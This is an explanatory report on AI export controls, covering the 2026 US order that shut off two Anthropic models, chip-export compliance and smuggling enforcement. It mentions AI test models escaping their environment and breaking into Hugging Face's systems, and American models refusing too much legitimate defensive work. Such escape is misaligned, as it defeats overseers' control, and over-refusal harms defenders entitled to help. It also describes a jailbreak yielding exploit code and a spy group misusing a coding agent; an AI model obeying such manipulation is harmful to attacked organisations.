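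Facial recognition, for example, has been difficult to add to control lists. The same methods unlock phones, verify bank customers, pick suspects out of crowds and help armies identify people from drones. Bromley and Maletta report that in July 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed controlling systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". The department took comments until September, but Bromley and Maletta found no evidence that it adopted the rule. In 2016, the European Commission proposed including biometrics in a new control on surveillance technology. Companies and member states objected, and the final law left the word out.

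Adding facial recognition to the Wassenaar lists would be harder still, because additions need consensus and Russia has reportedly blocked new entries on emerging technologies since it invaded Ukraine. The members' guidelines also advise against listing components in general commercial use.

Governments could instead widen their military end-use controls to cover more high-risk countries and customers, including those likely to use AI in grave violations of humanitarian or human rights law. These controls suit a general-purpose technology better than a list does because they apply regardless of what the developer intended. Officials could use them to stop the sale of an off-the-shelf program to a defence ministry, but only if someone notices that the ministry is the customer. The ministry may order through a civilian company, and exporters' internal checks vary widely.

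The main objection to wide coverage is that it would burden ordinary trade. Brockmann accepts that controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and commerce. A software company that needed a licence for each of 50,000 foreign customers would file more than three times as many applications as Britain received for standard individual licences in 2025. Officials could issue one general licence for all the low-risk sales, but they would then examine none of them individually. A control limited to a few destinations and customers would avoid most of this burden, so the objection applies more to broad list entries than to wider end-use controls.

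### How the European Union, the United States and China differ

The EU's current dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, gives all 27 member states one control list and one set of basic rules. But national authorities issue the licences, and national law governs military items. If officials classified the dataset or the fine-tuned model as military, the regulation would not apply to it, though it would still apply to the off-the-shelf program.

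The catch-all also varies within the EU. A member state may extend it from exporters who know of a forbidden end use to those who have grounds to suspect one. A table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that 15 countries, including Italy and Sweden, have adopted this extension. Belgium has adopted it in part, and 11 countries, including France and Germany, have not adopted it. A Swedish company that suspects a customer of planning a forbidden end use may therefore need a licence for a model that a German company with the same suspicions could export without one.

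The regulation has a special catch-all for unlisted surveillance items that a customer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It applies only to items designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunications systems. Bromley and Maletta explain that it could therefore include software that searches for faces in data extracted from people's phones, but excludes facial recognition that works on images from visible street cameras, which an authoritarian government can use to do a great deal of harm.

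Until recently the EU added items to its control list only after the supplier regimes had agreed on them. In 2025, with the Wassenaar Arrangement deadlocked, the EU listed several items that all its member states had wanted on the Wassenaar list, such as quantum computers and some semiconductor technologies. It could add narrow AI systems the same way if the member states agreed.

The United States has long been more willing to act alone, and since the 1970s it has controlled police equipment that no regime lists. In *A Tale of Two Systems*, Bromley and Brockmann (2024) find that American and European officials cooperate more than they used to, but that their controls still differ considerably in substance and focus. US controls on AI have concentrated on computing power and on China. The abandoned Diffusion Framework covered closed model weights only if training the model took more than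 10²⁶ operations. The US government has also acted case by case, as with a directive on two models in June 2026.

American law places few controls on training data. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites reports that the six leading Chinese laboratories spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. These companies hire professionals to write worked examples, and also build simulated offices where AI agents practise tasks. A Justice Department programme bars or restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China but excludes data that does not relate to individuals. Dagher wants to extend the programme to made-to-order training data. The extension would ban sales to named Chinese developers and require sellers to find out who owns their other customers, but it would leave public datasets unrestricted.

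The proposal is more practical than most controls on data, because four American companies hold over three-quarters of the market and have few customers. But it would restrict training data for an AI legal assistant as well as for a missile seeker. In Maurer's terms, its purpose is advantage, since it is meant to slow a rival's whole AI industry and applies whether or not the data has any link to a weapon.

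China may become the first major power to apply export controls to large models as a class. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the controls would cover a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion weights or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The ranking would adjust automatically as models improve, unlike the fixed computer thresholds of the 1990s, but officials would have to choose how to measure capability.

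China's draft would also prohibit exports of the core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A rule based on training data avoids the difficult question of what a model's developer intended, but foreign officials could not check how China applied it.

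China would still allow most AI exports. Open-source technology would receive an automatic licence, so a developer could release a model above the size threshold, such as Kimi K3, after reporting it. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign army could therefore use a restricted Chinese model over the internet even if the developer had no licence to export the weights.

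## Can access to a running AI model be controlled as an export?

China's draft would leave access to running models uncontrolled, but the United States has already tried to control it. In June 2026 the US government required a licence for any foreigner to use two American models, and the developer responded by switching them off worldwide. Access is easy to cut off because a company can shut down a model on its own servers within hours, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded file. However, lawyers dispute whether American law lets the government treat access as an export.

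### The first control on model weights

When BIS first put AI models on its control list, it controlled their weights. The entry, 4E091, was part of the January 2025 Diffusion Framework and covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40 per cent of their advertised speed, 10,000 H200 chips would take about 290 days to perform that many operations. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also told companies that rent out computing power to treat a request to train such a model as a warning sign if the customer was based in certain countries. BIS never enforced the entry, because it shelved the whole framework.

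Even if enforced, 4E091 would not have affected most users, because they never receive a closed model's weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a control on those weights would instead apply to some of the developer's own staff. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States who is not a permanent resident counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

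An export control on a model's weights guards against someone abroad copying the model, but it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from opening an account and asking the model how to break into a power company's network.

### From 12 June to 1 July 2026

The American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

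On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without issuing a public rule. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover.

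A second letter on 26 June exempted a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the terms, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could name everyone who would use it, which nobody could do for Fable 5.

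On 30 June the department lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, some of them foreign.

### Competing accounts of the trigger

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

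Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and enabled only routine defensive work. When it repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who saw the Amazon findings and also thought they contained only questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

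Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result. But outsiders can repeat its test, whereas the government did not disclose its evidence when it acted.

Other explanations have circulated. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions a claim that Anthropic shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos, though the report had a single source and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

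Some people saw the order as revenge. Anthropic was already in court with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

The jailbreak explanation best fits the settlement, since Anthropic got Fable 5 back by building a better filter. That does not rule out a political motive for choosing such a drastic measure.

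In July Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Kessler attributed the evaluation to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

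Kessler also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval for an is-informed letter. BIS could therefore stop a model worldwide with less consultation than it needs to license a shipment of chips.

### The legal dispute

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

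Both grounds apply only if using a model counts as an export. In its older opinions, BIS treated using software over a network much like renting computing power, and considered neither an export. As *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains, a company could keep software on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, letting a Canadian use Fable 5 to check a contract is not an export.

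The government's best reply is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software might well cover working code for breaking into a computer.

But this argument supports controlling certain answers, and Fable 5 already had filters to block them. To justify withholding every answer from every foreigner, the government would have to show that the filters did not work, and the two sides dispute whether they did.

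The government could instead argue that the model as a whole is controlled technology. It would then have to name the controlled item that the model is necessary for, and Mayer Brown finds no such item in the letter.

The order's worldwide scope is also hard to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence agencies in named countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences for users everywhere, including Canada and France. A Chinese agency could log in through an account in a friendly country, but that risk is a reason to check accounts or to restrict places where diversion is common, as BIS did when it singled out five countries in its November rule on chips. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS relied on these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

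The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Critics infer from the bill that BIS did not yet have this authority. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt.

Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter whether the department had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's testimony about the lack of a formal review suggests that the department had not completed the consultation.

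Overall, the government has a plausible claim to control dangerous answers and a weak claim to control all use by all foreigners.

The November 2026 rule on data centres did not settle whether access to a running model can be controlled as an export. BIS regulated remote computing largely through the chips inside the data centre, and shipping those chips abroad is an export on any reading of the law. When a person in Paris uses a model on a server in Virginia, nobody ships a chip abroad. The rule narrows the older opinions but does not completely overturn them.

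The courts have not resolved this question either. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 24 June that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had sued the government that month because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. Legion argues that the directive exceeded the government's legal powers and wants a federal court in Washington to cancel it. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The government lifted the requirement about a week after Legion sued, so a judge may decide there is nothing left to rule on. No ruling or dismissal appears to have been reported since.

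### What the shut-off did for security

The order was a form of non-proliferation, and the underlying danger is real. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers pretended to be running defensive tests and used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group used a commercial product, so it did not need to import chips or steal model weights.

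Withdrawing access to a model deals with a state that turns hostile more directly than chip controls can, because the state keeps any chips it has already bought but only the answers it has already received from the model. A state also cannot stockpile access as it can weapons or chips.

The June order was poorly targeted, however. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got everything in the Amazon report from models that stayed available. The shut-off would have prevented serious harm only if somebody was about to find a much broader jailbreak that gave access to the abilities Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5. That was possible, since the leading closed models were well ahead of open-weight ones at exploiting vulnerabilities. But Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had yet found a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour.

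Much of the harm fell on defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. More than 100 experts complained in an open letter, quoted in Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, that the controls had taken the best models from defenders. An attacker who was already using another model lost nothing. The total harm is hard to estimate because the shut-off was short and nobody has shown that any attack succeeded because of it.

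### Allied reactions

The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, the think tank CEPA points out, but users in Britain lost access to it along with everyone else.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Access was also shut off in the United States, which supports this view. But Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* points out that a legal or political dispute inside the United States is enough to cause problems for British organisations, even if America is not hostile. This point matters more to a government deciding which systems to rely on for its defence. A similar worry about GPS helped persuade the EU to build Galileo.

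Most allies cannot build a rival to the leading American models, so they are more likely to turn to existing alternatives, many of them Chinese. Five senators warned of this in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), noting that the share price of one Chinese laboratory, already under American trade restrictions, roughly doubled after the shut-off. The rise suggests that investors expected some customers to switch, but it is only weak evidence of what customers will do.

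In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, places the case among many strict controls that encouraged buyers to look for other suppliers, including those on night-vision equipment and encryption. He is no more hopeful about selling freely, because some of the technology would then reach China and Russia. Access to models allows a middle course that most of those goods did not. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, and a supplier could keep such a guarantee while still suspending individual accounts.

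### The safeguards Anthropic conceded

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifies the user.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a small error rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million programming requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99 of them but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every harmful one.

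Many of the requests most likely to look suspicious come from people who defend networks, and CyberScoop expects the changes to make Fable 5 harder to use for that work. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the five senators, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work.

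Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify them of serious jailbreaks, and to provide computing power for government testing. Some of these promises extended cooperation that had begun almost two years earlier. They may be more useful than the filter, because they could help officials find a problem before release, when it could be fixed without cutting off anyone's access.

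Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why they justified a worldwide ban.

### Is there now a repeatable procedure?

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence.

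The June letter made the scheme less voluntary in practice. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. When the controls ended, Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to limit initial access to its new model, GPT-5.6. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that about 20 organisations were approved, with no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default.

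The scheme lacked a published test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release abroad. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, so they would seldom restrict one. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too, which would cover nearly every advanced model. The second approach is easier to administer and avoids waiting until an ability has spread. But restricting one model when others offer the same help denies an attacker very little, so the first is the better guide for a control that also takes tools from allies.

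Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that could help officials judge how serious a jailbreak is. They would score each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Officials would need to check such scores themselves, because developers have a reason to rate their own failures as minor.

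In August the senators were still asking for the government's criteria, the names of the responsible officials and a way for companies to appeal. Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but the November rule dealt with chips and data centres. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, and BIS could exempt allies in advance.

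HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has also changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic becomes able to sort its customers this way, a future order would no longer have to cut off Americans. That would remove much of the domestic pressure to end a ban quickly, and more of the burden would fall on users in allied countries.

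## What do exporters have to do, and how is evasion caught?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because it could not tell within 90 minutes which of its users were foreign. Exporters of AI chips have longer to check their customers, but they have to answer harder questions, such as who ultimately owns a company and who will use its computers over a network. An exporter's internal compliance programme is the set of procedures it uses to find these answers and act on them. Officials examine the licence applications they receive, but they seldom hear of a sale that an exporter wrongly believes needs no licence.

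### An order for 2,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, orders 250 servers, each containing eight Nvidia B200 chips, from an American manufacturer. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the order is worth $80 million. The buyer is a year old, belongs to a holding company in Singapore and plans to rent computing power to businesses across the region.

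The manufacturer's managers first have to give its compliance staff the power to stop a sale. The sales department will want this order to go ahead, so a compliance officer who reports to the head of sales will find it hard to stop it. Staff also need a set procedure for reporting doubts to their superiors, and the law firm Diaz Trade Law advises exporters to review that procedure.

Classification is the easiest step. The B200's data sheet lists a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, far above the threshold of 4,800. Building the chip into a foreign-made server would not avoid the November 2026 rule on data centres, which still applies to the American parts inside, according to Morrison Foerster. Under the same rule, a shipment to Malaysia needs a licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The manufacturer therefore knows it must apply.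 Applications took 62 days on average in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*.

Next, the exporter checks the names and addresses of everyone involved in the sale against government lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence even for many items other buyers can receive without one. Software runs this check in seconds, but it finds only names already on the lists, and a year-old company is unlikely to be on them. A listed buyer may also use another name. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million for supplying listed organisations in China. One was a military university that ordered under a different name, and some of Cadence's employees in China knew who it was.

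Ownership takes longer to check. A buyer with a Chinese parent needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). Officials would probably refuse it one. The Malaysian company register may show only the holding company in Singapore. The people who own that company may be listed in a register closed to the public, so the exporter asks the buyer for a chart of its owners and often has to trust the chart.

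BIS wants exporters to check ownership much more thoroughly. Under its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, exports to a company need the same licences as exports to a listed organisation if listed organisations together own at least half of the company. If one listed company held 30 per cent of the Malaysian buyer and another held 25 per cent, the rule would cover the buyer even though neither owner controlled it. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that no screening product on the market can add up stakes across different lists. European privacy law and a Chinese law against foreign sanctions may also forbid exporters to collect ownership data.

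An exporter could break the Affiliates Rule without knowing about the owners, although Mondaq's *BIS Rule Significantly Expands Reach of Entity List Export Controls* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would consider the exporter's knowledge when setting a penalty. An exporter that could not identify the owners would have to investigate further or apply for a licence, according to National Law Review. BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

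The exporter also looks for warning signs. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) includes a large minority stake held by a company on a restricted-party list, or board members shared with one. Corporate Compliance Insights adds unusual shipping routes and inconsistent descriptions of the end use. For AI chips, the exporter can also check the buyer's power supply. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, so 250 servers need about 3.5 megawatts before cooling. A buyer that cannot show its building has that much power probably plans to put the servers somewhere else.

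An exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding such questions, because the export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. A company that ignores an obvious warning may be as liable as one that knew the truth.

Selling servers also involves sending information. The manufacturer's engineers may email documents, provide software or repair a fault over a remote connection. Installation manuals are mostly harmless, but the technology for developing or producing the chips can need a separate licence. The deemed export rule can require one even if a Chinese engineer sees the technology in California. The exporter can restrict who opens each file and log every download, but it has little control over what a customer does with a file afterwards or what an engineer says on a call.

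The exporter has to keep its contracts, correspondence and shipping papers for five years. If it also records every serial number, it can later identify a server that turns up in the wrong country. Auditors check how staff handled a sample of old orders. They can find carelessness as well as mistaken rules, such as Applied Materials' belief that final assembly in South Korea made its machines Korean.

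A company that finds a violation can report itself. In serious cases, BIS's guidelines allow a fine of up to the legal maximum, which for a large sale is twice its value, but they halve that limit if the company reported itself. For the $80 million order, the highest possible fine would fall from $160 million to $80 million. A company that expected the highest fine either way, and considered nothing but the fine, would gain from reporting itself only if it thought BIS was more likely than not to discover the violation. Fear of prosecution and the wish to keep receiving licences are further reasons to report.

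After delivery, the manufacturer can ask to visit the data centre and compare serial numbers. It may also notice that a server never connects to download updates, although that has innocent explanations. If the Malaysian company resells the servers, the manufacturer has no contract with the new owner and may not know that one exists.

### Who is using the chips?

The cloud company must also check its own customers. Under the November rule, it needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP, about a sixth of this order, to customers from China and the other listed countries. Morrison Foerster point out that this duty applies even to operators who took no part in the original export. When the manufacturer applies for its licence, it can describe the customers the cloud company expects, but not others who sign up later.

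The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. A provider can ask for company documents, check who pays the bills and see where users log in from. These checks work on customers who sign up openly, but less well on those who rent through an intermediary in a third country. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a similar duty for H200 buyers in China, mainly to keep out listed and military users.

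Providers know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so the volume threshold is easy to apply once they know who the customer is. They usually know much less about what the chips are computing, because customers expect privacy and often encrypt their data. If a customer claims to be running an exempt recommendation system rather than training a model, the provider may have to take the customer's word for it.

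The November rule regulates chips sent abroad, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The pending Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would cover foreigners' access to any item under the export regulations.

### How many chips have reached China outside the rules?

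Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the number from reported deals and other indirect evidence. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. At $40,000 each, that is about 25,000 chips. The total is a minimum because it excludes deals the reporters found no evidence of.

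Criminal cases provide stronger evidence about individual schemes. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China. The BIS annual report describes all three as executives of Super Micro, the American company that made the servers. One was a co-founder who sat on its board. Prosecutors say the servers passed through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

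At $40,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips, not far below the roughly 80,000 licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter of 2026. If the prosecutors are right about the amount, Grunewald and Fist's lower bound of 10,000 looks too low, though some of the shipments may have fallen outside 2024. Compliance programmes rely on managers to stop suspicious sales, but the alleged smugglers in this case were senior managers.

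### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles the buyer in the example. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), an interview with its researcher Chris McGuire, reports that in November 2023 a holding company owned by Alice Huang, later a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a new company registered in Singapore. The United States had tightened its rules on sales to companies with Chinese headquarters three weeks earlier. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider.

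Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience running a data centre, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

This buyer had a new owner and no customer orders, and it was making a purchase worth many times its assets. An exporter that took these warning signs seriously would have asked who was really paying, even though the buyer would have passed name screening and its documents listed an acceptable headquarters.

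Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In an opening statement, he had said he believed Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion. Huang denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

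According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang blamed the supply chain, saying the smuggling happens among "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia had tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed, where servers often stayed boxed for weeks or months before installation. Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and in June 2025 Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The general counsel had testified the day before Huang, and AP describes their accounts as contradictory.

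The list stopped only Nvidia's own sales. McGuire says Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. American rules do not forbid selling AI chips to a Chinese company inside the United States.

Jensen Huang also admitted to a personal relationship with Alice Huang that he had not reported to Nvidia's board. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. He told the senators that he did not believe this and had never shared confidential information with her. Even if the suspicion is wrong, compliance staff can hardly judge a customer independently if they do not know that their chief executive is close to one of its executives.

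Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Whether anyone broke the law depends on where the chips went and where Megaspeed is really based. Moving them to China without a licence would be smuggling. If they stayed in Southeast Asia but Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China, its suppliers needed licences that they did not have. If Megaspeed was a genuine Singaporean company renting computing power to Alibaba, BIS's older opinions allowed this until November 2026.

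McGuire thinks the affair shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, similarly asks whether companies can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". The November rule shifts some of the work to officials, because a company like Megaspeed can no longer import these chips into Singapore without a licence. Officials then need enough staff to check what applicants tell them.

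### How much can BIS check?

BIS can visit a buyer before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. In the 2025 fiscal year it completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, roughly 560 for each check before shipment.

Visits after delivery are also rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the figures for China and Hong Kong.

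| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after delivery | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | About 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | About 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | About 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | About 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | About 10,300 |

These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, since most exports are not AI chips and BIS concentrates on risky shipments. But the auditors also found that BIS did not always follow up on the checks it had chosen. Of the 642 in the table, 99 were still open in its records months or years later, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases, BIS had not added Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results to its watch list. Its computer system could not send reminders, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. A separate audit of exports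 to Russia and Belarus in May 2026 found weaknesses in how BIS selects high-risk shipments, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General.

Checks in China would not have caught the schemes that prosecutors describe, because the paperwork named buyers in Southeast Asia. BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, when its head asked Congress for money to raise the number to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Officers abroad did about 88 per cent of the year's checks. If there were 12 officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week, and these covered every kind of controlled product.

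GAO counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but found no long-term plan for how many people the bureau needs. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes significant staff turnover since then. The Commerce Department (2026) acknowledged in February that its enforcement resources were "spread thin". BIS has asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, nearly double its previous budget of $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The money would pay for 290 more agents and, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65.

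BIS had an enforcement budget of only $87 million in 2025 to police all dual-use exports. The servers in the Super Micro indictment were worth almost 30 times that. BIS relies on penalties to make up for having few inspectors. It imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million the year before, and its investigations led to 65 convictions in the fiscal year.

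The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the deal or about $374,000, whichever is greater. David Peters, who heads export enforcement, considers this too low to deter violations, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. If a smuggler's profit is 30 per cent of the goods' value and the fine is 200 per cent, BIS must catch more than 15 per cent of such deals for the fines to exceed the profits on average. Even then, a company with no assets may never pay. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American courts can reach.

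BIS also wants foreign governments to do more. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face measures such as import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. Officials in Singapore or Malaysia can enter buildings that American officers cannot, so their help may be worth more than a few dozen extra visits.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

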